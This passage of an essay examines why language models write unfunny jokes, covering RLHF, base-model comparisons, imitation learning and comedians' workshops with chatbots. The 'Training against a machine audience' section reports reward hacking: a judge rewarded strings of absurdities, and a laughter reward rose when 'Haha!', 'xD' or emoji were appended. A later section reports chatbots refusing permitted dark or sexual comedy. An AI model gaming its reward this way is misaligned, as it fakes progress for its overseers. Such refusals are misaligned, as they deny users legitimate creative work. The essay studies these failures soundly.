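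The preferences also came from Llama rather than from people. When three people judged 60 pairs of jokes, Llama matched their consensus on 35 (58.3%). If there were only two options, random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight. DPO may therefore have taught the model very little about what people find funny.

Two smaller results are similar. Ajayi and Mitra fine-tuned HumorGen on 998 jokes by Shaun Eli, a stand-up comedian, and its rating fell from 1,084 to 653. They attribute the drop to the difference between live and written comedy, which is plausible. But a language model that judges jokes may also favour the kind that language models write. Training HumorGen to reason before it joked usually lowered its rating too, because the model began to explain its jokes.

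### Training against a machine audience

A flawed judge does more damage when a model is trained directly on its scores. In a hobby experiment, someone used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to write jokes that GPT-4.1 would score highly, and the scores rose. When the scoring guide rewarded originality, the jokes became strings of absurdities, often with a "bonus joke" added at the end. GPT-4.1 gave them good marks, but the experimenter didn't find them funny. Although the test was informal and had no human ratings, it shows how easily a model can learn what a particular judge rewards.

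Larson (2026) studied such weaknesses more systematically in *Comedic Fool's Gold*. The aim was to train a model to be good-humoured in ordinary conversation, such as when sorting out a supply closet with a colleague. Another language model played the colleague, and a third predicted the colleague's response. The model being trained received a higher reward the more likely that response was to begin with laughter.

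Larson first checked how easy this reward was to fool. Adding "Haha!" to the end of a reply raised the log probability of laughter by 6.36 on average, making it nearly 600 times as likely. Laughter by the colleague earlier in the conversation also raised the score, whatever the trained model had written. Removing laughter from both speakers' lines before scoring prevented most of this, but "xD" and several emoji still raised the score.

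Larson tested an alternative reward meant to favour replies that were surprising but still made sense, which is close to incongruity and resolution. The reward depended on how far a reply was from an ordinary continuation of the conversation and how close it was to an unexpected one. Larson dropped it after it accepted 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies with their words randomly shuffled.

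The main experiment trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with the laughter reward in three successive runs, alongside rewards for staying on topic and not repeating itself. Larson scored each conversation with

C = F × (1 − S) × (1 + 0.5T) × B

F is the share of the model's replies that stay on topic, S measures how much the model repeats itself, and T is the predicted laughter. B is 0 if any reply contains Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, or text between asterisks, and 1 otherwise.

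In the last run, the average of C rose from 0.652 to 0.742, but T rose by only 0.0092. This was short of the 0.015 target that Larson had set in advance, and T missed the target again in two repeats. Since T enters the formula as 1 + 0.5T, its rise increased C by less than half a percent, or about 0.003 of the total gain of 0.090. Nearly all the rest came from staying on topic, repeating less and avoiding the banned characters and asterisks. Conversations with a score of zero fell from 184 to 110 in 1,000. The model hadn't learned to cheat by laughing at its own lines, but the training had mostly taught it to avoid mistakes, and no people rated the conversations to see whether it had become funnier.

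## Does RLHF hide an ability, or was it never learned?

A model that writes unfunny jokes may still be able to write funny ones, because RLHF may have hidden a comic ability that the model gained in pretraining. In the ideal case, RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer the starting model could give by a positive number, so a good joke can become very rare but not impossible. The other possibility is that the model never gained much comic ability in pretraining.

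### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a base model writes a good joke once in 50 attempts, and RLHF makes good jokes 20 times rarer. The tuned model then writes one in 1,000. A batch of 50 jokes has a 64% chance of including at least one good one if it comes from the base model, and a 5% chance if it comes from the tuned model. If the base model never learned to write jokes, both batches will be poor. The most direct test is therefore to compare a base model with its own tuned version.

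Retraining is another way to test this. If the ability is hidden, a few hundred or a few thousand funny examples should bring it back, because the training only has to reverse a shift in probabilities. Teaching an ability the model never learned should take far more examples.

If larger models are funnier after RLHF, that is weak evidence for either explanation, because both predict it. If the ability is missing, larger models should be funnier because they learn more from pretraining. If RLHF hides the ability, a larger base model that writes good jokes ten times as often as a smaller one should still do so about ten times as often after both receive the same penalty from RLHF.

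The answer may also depend on the kind of joke. Models process tokens rather than letters or sounds, so a base model may never properly learn which words sound alike. Satire depends more on meaning and tone. RLHF could therefore hide an ability to write satire even if bad puns come mostly from a gap in pretraining.

### The case for a hidden ability

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who has published fiction by GPT-3 since 2020, argues in *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?* that RLHF hides the ability. Branwen agrees that chatbots write badly, but blames tuning that made them bland and repetitive. A chatbot's writing gives only a lower bound on what the underlying model can do, because a sample can prove that an ability is present but not that it is absent.

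The essay's best evidence is that GPT-3's fiction from June 2020 still reads well, Branwen thinks, although GPT-4 is vastly better at programming. It would be odd for programming to improve so much while fiction got worse unless something besides the models' general ability had changed, and tuning is an obvious candidate. Branwen also points to ChatGPT's habit of rhyming when asked for a poem that doesn't rhyme. He suspects this comes from a combination of tokenization, RLHF and raters' tastes, though some researchers took it as a basic limit of language models. If Branwen is right, a new base model with a better way of choosing among its outputs could suddenly write much better fiction than any chatbot.

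The point about lower bounds is correct, but it doesn't show that the model has a hidden ability. A model that writes stale jokes may be unable to write better ones. Branwen goes further and argues that the underlying model must be much better, since its writing is merely boring even after heavy tuning. That follows only if the tuning did a lot of damage, which is what the two sides disagree about. The samples from 2020 are also hard to compare with a chatbot's answers, because people usually publish the outputs they like best but judge a chatbot by its first answer.

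### Does tuning only choose a format?

A broader theory, the superficial alignment hypothesis, would explain how an ability could survive tuning. It comes from *LIMA* (2023), which describes a base model that became a capable chatbot after tuning on only 1,000 examples. According to the hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and tuning teaches it which of many possible formats to use with people. An unfunny chatbot might then have learned to answer like a helpful assistant instead of a comedian.

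The hypothesis doesn't by itself support the view that RLHF hides an ability, though, because it concerns where a model's abilities come from and would be just as true of a model that had learned no comedy.

Some of the evidence comes from comparing the probabilities that base and tuned models give to each token. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, which found that SFT mainly shifts tokens that carry style and largely preserves meaning. This is less reassuring for comedy than for most writing. If tuning changed only "a gummy bear" to "a gummy grizzly", the joke would be lost even though a count of altered tokens would show almost no change.

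To find where SFT makes a difference, Zhao and colleagues compared the internal states of base and SFT models at each of the layers that text passes through. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, similarity stayed above 0.98 (where 1 means the same structure) for most of the layers and fell to about 0.94 in the last one. That fits the idea that tuning mostly adjusts how the model words its answers. But when they retrained only the middle layers on school mathematics, accuracy reached 37.5%, compared with 28% for a standard method that updates every layer. Retraining only the top or bottom fifth of the layers made the results worse. So the layers that change most aren't necessarily where useful learning happens.

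"Knowledge", "ability" and "format" are vague terms, and Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length. Given a model θ, the complexity of a task T at performance δ is

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters, and its length is measured in bits. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one if the program can use a pretrained model.

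On a test of school mathematics, none of the three base models scored above 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, roughly the length of a short paragraph) raised the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to 72.2%, so most of what the model needed must already have been in it. The program's size is an upper bound on the length needed, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

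With this definition, researchers could measure hidden comic ability by finding how long a prompt or how large a training set a model needs before an audience finds its jokes funny. They would have to average over many topics, because otherwise the shortest prompt or smallest training set would just contain one good joke. The caption contest experiment includes a crude example. A paragraph of advice in the prompt seems to have brought out some ability in Mistral, though not enough to match even median human captions.

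### Skills that keep improving

The main objection to the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many skills keep improving with more tuning. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from three families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding and other tasks. Performance P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

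P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to each case. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would raise the score by 58%.

The researchers then had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes. Training on about 100 examples removed most of the formatting errors, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. Someone who glanced at the answers after 100 examples could easily have thought the model had learned the task.

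In another test, a copy of Llama 3 8B trained on the 1,000 general examples from *LIMA* solved 14.7% of the mathematics problems, while a copy trained on 1,000 mathematics examples solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the first copy's 84.4% of the time and the second's 0.24% of the time. GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate copy on questions that required combining several facts, so judges don't always favor a chatbot's style over accuracy. Still, the mathematics result is a reason to be cautious about any evidence for hidden ability that rests on which answers a judge prefers.

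Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis requires only that a short program can reach a high score, not that a few examples can produce the best possible one. I think this settles much of the disagreement about mathematics, since a short program can take OLMo 3 to 72% even if the remaining problems need far more training. But the choice of δ is very important for comedy, because a hundred examples might be enough for a model to write jokes that people recognise as jokes but far too few for it to make them laugh.

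Tuning can also add ability. The best score Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get from the small model SmolLM3 on school mathematics rose from 58.4% before post-training to 82.8% after. Some of this gain may come from familiarity, because the post-training data included the training questions that accompany the test.

### Base models against their tuned versions

There seems to be no controlled comparison in which an audience rates jokes by a base model and by the same model after tuning. The nearest thing is a small poetry contest in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025). It compared the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with two tuned versions of it, one by Meta and one called Tulu. Each model wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. For each topic, crowdworkers compared five poems from each model in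 pairs, with separate sets of comparisons for originality, pleasantness and overall preference.

| Model | Contests won for originality | Contests won for pleasantness | Contests won for preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's tuned version | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model won all four originality contests, which would happen only about 1% of the time if the three models were equally original. One of its coffee poems describes adenosine and caffeine dancing through the writer's receptors, while Tulu's calls coffee "a soothing friend" and rhymes "air" with "care". The raters' preferences correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. RLHF on choices like these would do little to encourage stranger poems.

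This is decent evidence that tuning can suppress something the base model does well. It is weaker evidence about jokes, because a joke has to make sense, and an original line may not. People also preferred a tuned model's poem in three of the four contests. If they judged jokes the same way, they might find the base model's jokes more original but the tuned model's funnier.

West and Potts also asked the models for random whole numbers from 0 to 10. Meta's tuned model gave 7 most of the time. The base model also gave 7 more often than any other number, but by a much smaller margin, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing bias. Tuning may make stock jokes more common in a similar way.

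Fiction shows a similar mixture of causes. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue stories by human writers, and measured how unevenly each continuation moved from one subject to another. Human writers tend to stay with a subject for several sentences and then jump. For *New Yorker* stories, the base model's continuations were 8.0% less uneven than the originals. The gap grew to 15.1% after SFT and to 22.2% by the end of tuning, so more than a third of the final gap existed before tuning. The change from the base model to SFT is hard to interpret because the base model was given only the text to continue, while the later versions were also given instructions. Those instructions were the same for all the later versions, so this problem doesn't affect comparisons among them.

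Tuning also reduced the share of sentences that expressed conflict, surprise or curiosity, and increased the share with no strong emotion. That would be a serious loss in a sitcom. Li and colleagues measured variation but didn't assess whether any of the continuations were good or funny.

A model's judgement may change less than its writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through SFT and DPO. They measured how surprising each family's stories were, per token, to a model from the other family. The trained models' stories were less surprising than the base model's, by 7.0% to 9.2% in one family and 24% to 25% in the other. When the same models judged pairs of stories, however, training barely increased their preference for the more predictable one. We might expect this result if tuning changed what a model writes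 more than what it can recognise. But training also harmed the models' judgement in some ways, making it more sensitive to a story's length and to the order in which the stories appeared.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models matched human behaviour better than their tuned versions in almost every comparison. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruct models and 0.14 for reasoning models. In the Qwen family, newer base models matched people better than older ones, but the gap between base and instruct versions widened. A comedy writer has to predict how an audience will react, though matching people's behaviour isn't the same as amusing them.

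### Why the comparison is hard to make fair

A base model only continues text, so researchers who want a joke from it usually have to give it a document that a joke would naturally follow, such as a page from a joke book. If that page contains ten excellent jokes by people, the base model gets help that the tuned model hasn't had. The base model may also fail on a bare prompt because the prompt doesn't make the task clear.

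Selection can also reverse the result. Suppose an audience's scores for a tuned model's jokes average 5 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for a base model's jokes average 4, with a standard deviation of 2. If the scores follow a bell curve and each model tells one joke, the tuned model's is funnier about two times in three. But if somebody picks the funniest of 20 from each, the expected scores are about 6.9 for the tuned model and 7.7 for the base model. The base model's best joke has the higher expected score once there are at least four jokes from each to choose from. West and Potts's results are a little like this. The base model's poems had a median rank of only 10.5 out of 15 for preference, yet one of them won a contest.

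Base models also wander off the subject or stop making sense more often than models trained with RLHF. Discarding those outputs makes the base model look better than it is. Keeping them means the comparison measures the ability to stay on task as well as the ability to write a joke, and some readers will laugh at the nonsense, as viewers of *Nothing, Forever* did.

A fairer test would give both models the same set-ups and have them write only the punchlines. The researchers could collect 20 punchlines per set-up from each model and have an audience rate them all without knowing which model wrote which. The average rating would show how funny each model normally is, and the ratings of its best few punchlines would show how funny it can be.

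Another way to look for abilities that tuning has suppressed is to combine the base and tuned models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that switches between the two token by token. The base model provides variety, the tuned model provides quality, and the system balances the two better than the methods it was compared with. The base model evidently still has something to contribute, but one of the main measures of quality came from a reward model, and the results don't include a test of jokes.

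### What retraining and size have shown so far

Retraining can change how well a model handles humour. Training on a few thousand caption preferences made GPT-4o much better at judging captions, and HumorGen, a model with 7 billion parameters, beat much larger models after supervised fine-tuning on about 12,000 jokes. Ajayi and Mitra conclude that the quality of a model's jokes depends on its command of comic techniques, such as escalation and brevity, and not on size alone.

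Twelve thousand jokes is a tiny amount of text beside the trillions of tokens in pretraining, so HumorGen may already have had the ability. But it may also have learned new techniques from those jokes, since larger models wrote them and another model picked the best. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to retrain a base model and its tuned version on the same jokes. If tuning had only hidden the ability, the tuned version should catch up with the base model after very few examples.

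Retraining can also do harm, as it did when HumorGen trained on Shaun Eli's stand-up. All four sample jokes that Ajayi and Mitra print from that version are riddles that begin with "Why did" and continue with "Because". One is about a Twitter bird that won't trade stocks because she might lose her "nest egg", which works as a pun. Another, about a House of Representatives vote, ends with a resolution that "got hung in the hallway", which has no obvious second meaning. The samples show how a small training set can leave a model with a recognisable form but unreliable logic, even without RLHF at that stage.

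Larger models have generally written better jokes. Claude 3 Opus wrote far better captions than the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, at least as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-5 led the ranking of joke writers. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5 were both extensively tuned, so tuning doesn't keep a model's jokes at the level of the weakest models' jokes. But these models also differ in their training data and methods, and the improvement is consistent with either explanation, that RLHF hides an ability or that the weaker models never learned it.

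### Rules against offence

A chatbot may also fail at comedy because its developer has instructed or trained it to avoid certain subjects. This is a separate cause, because a model could be able to write a joke and still refuse.

For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues ran workshops with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work. Ten took part at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and ten online later. Each spent about 45 minutes trying to write material with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, then filled in questionnaires and joined a group discussion. They used the chatbots to brainstorm, criticise drafts, translate and plan choreography.

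Many participants found the chatbots useful for writing a quick first draft or structuring a sketch, but not for writing jokes. One said the chatbot could supply a set-up, but added, "I more often than not provide the punchline". Six called the output bland or generic, and one compared it to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". On an index of how well a tool supports creative work, the chatbots averaged 54.6 out of 100, where 50 counts as mediocre and 90 as excellent.

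The comedians also had trouble getting chatbots to write sexual material, dark humour and offensive jokes. One chatbot refused to write a comic monologue about Asian women, saying it wanted to be respectful and inclusive, but wrote one from the perspective of a white man. When another comedian asked for dark material, the chatbot apparently took the request as a sign of suicidal thoughts and stopped helping. Some participants saw the refusals as censorship that most affected minorities, who often joke about their own lives and the prejudice they face.

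A model may fail to give a comedian a usable joke because it refuses, writes too cautiously or lacks skill, and each problem needs a different remedy. A refusal contains no joke to judge, and it may come from a filter separate from the model's writing. If so, loosening the filter would show whether the model can write a good joke. A cautious model writes a joke but softens the target or adds a reassuring moral. That can ruin the joke as well as the tone, because according to the benign violation theory, a joke needs something wrong or threatening to be funny.

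A lack of skill shows when models fail at harmless comedy, such as writing a good scene about Jerry learning bubble sort or explaining why a bear with no teeth is a gummy bear. Content rules can't easily account for those failures, because neither task requires offending anyone. The rules also don't explain why four of the five models that played Cards Against Humanity chose crude cards more often than people did.

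Most of the comedians thought developers could solve the moderation problems, but considered other limits more fundamental. They said a model has no life of its own to draw on and doesn't know who is in the room. A joke that works in Los Angeles may fail in Raleigh, and an insult that is funny from one performer may be cruel from another. Some of this context could go into a prompt, so not all of these limits are permanent.

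The study has good evidence about what frustrated these comedians but much weaker evidence about the cause. Before they started, the researchers expected complaints about blandness, bias, censorship and missing context, and the discussion questions covered those topics. No audience rated the material, and the chatbots are now about three years old. The study didn't include a base model, so it can't show whether the bland jokes came from RLHF.

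### When developers have other priorities

Writing can also get worse because a developer concentrates on something else. At a meeting with developers in January 2026, somebody asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was unwieldy and hard to read. TechRadar's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI screwed up the writing quality on ChatGPT 5.2* quotes him as saying, "I think we just screwed that up". He hoped later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5, an earlier model. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he said the company had put coding and reasoning first, and he presented the decline as a trade-off in resources rather than a permanent change of direction.

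This evidence is useful because it comes from a developer with no obvious reason to exaggerate the fault. It shows that a newer model can write worse while its maker improves it in other ways, which is the pattern Branwen noticed between GPT-3 and GPT-4. But the complaints were about clarity, not comedy, and Altman didn't say which stage of training caused the decline. If OpenAI could fix the writing by repeating only the post-training, with the same base model and few new examples, that would be a good reason to think the base model already had the ability.

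## What do these failures show about the limits of learning by imitation?

Pretraining and SFT train a language model to reproduce examples, while RLHF trains it to score highly, even if the highest-scoring answer looks like none of the examples. Many people explain unfunny chatbots by saying that a model which copies people's writing picks up how comedy sounds but not why it works. That explanation doesn't cover what the model learns from RLHF.

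### What a perfect copy can do

Suppose the examples come from a source that produces text y with probability d(y), and the model gives y the probability p(y). Training lowers the model's average surprisal on the examples, which is

−Σ d(y) log p(y) = −Σ d(y) log d(y) + KL(d ‖ p)

Only the KL term depends on the model, and it reaches its minimum of zero when p equals d. A perfect copy therefore produces each text as often as the source does. If 1 in 50 of the source's jokes is good, the copy will also produce good jokes at a rate of 1 in 50.

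Developers can raise this ceiling by choosing better examples, and users can raise it by prompting the model to imitate the better part of the source. Examples also leave out the reasons behind them, which is harder to fix. A comedian may try a line in several clubs, drop the versions that fail and publish the one that works. A model trained on the published line gets no information about the failed versions or what was wrong with them. It might learn what makes a line work from thousands of successful ones, or it might learn something easier, such as their length.

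RLHF supplies some of the examples of failure that learning by imitation lacks, because every comparison includes a rejected answer. But the reward model learns to score answers by reproducing people's choices, so the reward that the language model is trained to increase is itself an imitation of the raters' judgement.

### Copies of ChatGPT

The clearest experiment on copying is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). Several teams had already fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and claimed to have nearly caught up with it. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online or collected for research. They used only supervised fine-tuning, with no reward model.

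About 70 crowdworkers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

The copies did much worse on questions with known answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, where ChatGPT scored 31%:

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
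|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to factual questions | 22 | 27 |

Training on the conversations made both models less accurate. Format may explain some of the drop, because the test requires an exact match and a chatty model may put the right name inside a paragraph. But the conversations didn't improve the models' scores on exam questions or programming either.

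Imitation did change the models' style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained copy and 83% for ChatGPT itself when asked again. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 99% after training on only 20 million tokens.

One prompt was a question about how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. ChatGPT and the copy both opened with an overview, listed the differences and ended with a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly right, but the copy wrongly described REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action. The standard version has no critic. Crowdworkers without the time or expertise to check can easily miss such errors, as they did with the assertive answers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment.

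Copying did teach the models something about facts when the examples focused on facts. For the last row of the table, the researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 factual questions with answers, and training on these closed 7 of the 11 points between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT. So copying can teach more than style, but a modest, mixed collection of answers teaches style quickly and adds little knowledge. Using a larger base model helped much more than adding conversations, which fits the superficial alignment hypothesis.

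Gudibande and colleagues also warn that training a model on facts it hasn't learned may teach it to guess. The same could happen with jokes. If a model misses the second meaning in a punchline, training on that punchline can still teach it to end on a short, surprising phrase. That may be why HumorGen, after training on a stand-up comedian's material, wrote riddles whose endings had no second meaning.

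The copies also picked up ChatGPT's caution, including its habit of declining questionable requests. A model that has had no preference training can therefore acquire a style that raters rewarded in another model. This may be how OLMo 3's Think version lost much of its variety during SFT.

### What later copies learned

Models have since learned far more than style by copying. In 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them step-by-step reasoning generated by its R1 model. One of the fine-tuned models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. The same base model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead.

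This shows that a model can learn more than the surface of what it copies, but it doesn't contradict the results of 2023. The examples concentrated on problems that need reasoning, much as the 6,000 questions had on facts, and the base model was much stronger than LLaMA. Worked reasoning also includes steps that a finished answer leaves out. Joke collections rarely include anything similar, such as the comedian's discarded versions. HumorGen, which learned from larger models' jokes, is probably the nearest equivalent in comedy.

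Copying one person's style can be harder than copying a genre. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on imitating 100 Amazon reviewers. The researchers chose reviewers who wrote very consistently, which should have made the task easier. They measured how far apart reviews were in style, much as Karouzos and colleagues did for meaning. Two reviews by the same person were typically 0.20 apart, compared with 0.37 for two by different people.

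Most of the models struggled to pass as the reviewer. Gemini seemed to do best, but it reused sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human authors repeat themselves. The models worked only from samples in a prompt, so fine-tuning them on each reviewer might have worked better. Still, the result may help explain why a generated *Seinfeld* scene can have the right layout, which thousands of scripts share, but give George lines that don't suit him, since his voice is much more like one reviewer's style.

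### Combining *Seinfeld* with bubble sort

In the April 2023 podcast episode *Cal Newport's Thoughts on ChatGPT*, Newport, a computer scientist, used the bubble sort scene to explain how ChatGPT writes. In his simplified account, the model picks the most relevant words in the text so far and searches human writing for similar passages. Each passage counts as a vote for the word that came next in it, and the model picks a word at random, weighted by the votes.

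Features of the request change how much each vote counts. For the bubble sort scene, passages from *Seinfeld* scripts and from textbooks on sorting count for more. If the scene has reached a joke, words from jokes in *Seinfeld* scripts count for more still. Training adjusts the rules that control this process, and Newport estimates that the rules in GPT-3 would fill 1.5 million books. He acknowledges that the network doesn't literally search, but holds a condensed and jumbled version of these steps.

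He concludes that ChatGPT can write in any combination of known styles about any combination of known subjects, but can do nothing else. It has no model of what it is writing about, so it can't check whether the text makes sense.

In the Seinfeld scene, George says that even a monkey could learn bubble sort, and Jerry replies, "I'm not a monkey. I'm a comedian." The exchange has the rhythm of the show and mentions the right algorithm, but the joke doesn't depend on the algorithm and would work just as well if Jerry were learning French verbs.

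But Newport's conclusion goes further than his account supports. Some of the rules in his 1.5 million books could track which guest is standing next to Carol in the wedding scene, or register that "pass" has a second meaning. A large enough set of these rules would be hard to distinguish from a model of the scene. We would need experiments, not just a description of word-by-word prediction, to tell whether training produces such rules.

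Programming is a good test of Newport's view. He pointed out that Stack Overflow, a site for programmers' questions, had banned ChatGPT's answers because so many were wrong, and he blamed this on the model not knowing what sorting means. Models have since become far better at programming, though they still write one token at a time. So writing one token at a time can't have prevented them from producing working programs.

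### Can text alone teach meaning?

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more general argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a model trained only on form can't learn meaning because it never encounters anything outside language to relate the form to.

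"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment about a very clever octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and eventually starts replying in place of one of them. This works for small talk. But when the other person reports that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't come up with a useful plan, because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

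The octopus could learn to tell jokes that people had liked before, and perhaps even some new puns, because texts about sweets and teeth contain both uses of "gummy". It should have more trouble with the wedding scene, which depends on people standing in a row and on what it means to put an arm round somebody's ex-wife.

The usual reply is that predicting text well may require a model of whatever the text describes. For example, keeping track of where everybody is helps to predict who speaks next to Carol after George changes places. Next-token training favours any internal model that lowers surprisal, even if the training text never states it. This gives training a way to produce an understanding of what the text describes, but doesn't guarantee it. The training pressure may also be weak in comedy, where recognising a callback improves the prediction of only a word or two.

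Bender and Koller's premise also fits current systems less well than those of 2020. Many models now train on pictures as well as text, and reinforcement learning adds information about whether a program ran or a reader was satisfied.

*Language Models Model Language* (2025) objects to judging models by "grounded meaning", arguing that only particular linguistic theories require it. It prefers the linguist Mańczak's view that a language is the totality of its texts, organised by frequency. On this view, models do model language, and their flaw is that they "*only* model language". This defends their grasp of language but leaves out much of comedy, which also depends on an audience that a script doesn't contain.

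Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods behind modern neural networks, has cited models' explanations of jokes as a sign that they understand. Explaining a new joke is good evidence that a model is doing more than recombining text it has seen, because it has to find a second meaning that no text has pointed out. The evidence is much weaker for old jokes, as the tests with altered puns showed. A model that can explain a joke may still be unable to use the same idea itself.

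### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tried to measure how often models can state an idea but not use it. They begin by asking why exams work. A teacher can test a student with a few questions because people misunderstand ideas in a limited number of ways. Somebody who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

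They formalize an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant statement or example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if every interpretation a human might hold that matches f* on S also matches it everywhere else. A model has potemkin understanding if its f matches f* on S but not everywhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were said to be façades with no houses behind them.

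The researchers used definitions as keystones, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognise examples, write an example that met given requirements, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the words didn't rhyme.

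Overall, the models got 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. For recognition, the paper reports an error rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing, or about 27% wrong.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study didn't give people the same tasks. It also argues that doubling the error rates inflates them. The doubling is confusing, but the post halves all the figures, even though the paper's caption indicates that only the recognition scores were doubled.

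The missing human comparison is the more serious problem. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but examples can't show how often people make mistakes. They did try a stricter keystone, which required a model to recognise several examples correctly as well as define the concept, but this improved its later answers only modestly.

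The three tasks also differ in how much they show. Many people can define irony or explain why a joke works but can't write a good example, so failures at writing needn't be peculiar to machines. It is stranger for a model that can define irony to fail to recognise an example. Some of the literary failures may also come from tokenization, which hides rhymes and syllables from the model, but tokenization can't explain mistakes in game theory.

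In a further test, each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and was then separately asked to classify what it had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2%. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, but it was no better at writing examples and got more of the editing tasks wrong (52% against 36%). A model can evidently become more consistent without getting better at using what it knows. All the models in the study were tuned, so we can't tell from it whether the gap comes from copying or from preference training.

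### Newer tests of knowing and using

Later experiments on different tasks had mixed results. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models that can identify characters' beliefs also use them to predict and judge actions. On one set of stories, a Llama model identified what a character knew 99.4% of the time, but was right only 27.5% of the time about what the character would do or whether an action was reasonable. A model with this problem might correctly state that George hasn't heard about the party and still have him turn up with a present. The gap was much smaller on a second set of stories, and changing how the models worked through the questions partly closed it.

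*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) asked three models to work out and apply an invented law of nature, under which very different quantities all decay at the same rate. None of the 15 attempts passed every stage. Typically, a model named the decay correctly, then used ordinary physics to calculate a specific case. The sample is very small, but the mistake matters for comedy because many comic scenes depend on an invented rule. The wedding scene, for example, works only as long as Jerry refuses to compare guests who aren't neighbours.

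By contrast, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that reasoning models answered almost every question correctly on short stories that psychologists use to test social understanding. Some had slightly more trouble with sarcasm and double bluffs. In one story, a father comments on a messy kitchen. Two models considered that he might be sarcastic, but missed the joke and made the reasonable guess that he had only looked at the part that was already clean.

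Probability may explain some of this unevenness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a result by McCoy and colleagues, in which GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, even though the decoding rule was the same. Reasoning models do much better, but their accuracy still depends on how likely the answer is. This is a weakness for writing comedy, because the logic of a joke often leads to a sentence that few people would have written.

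### Why a laugh is harder to check than a proof

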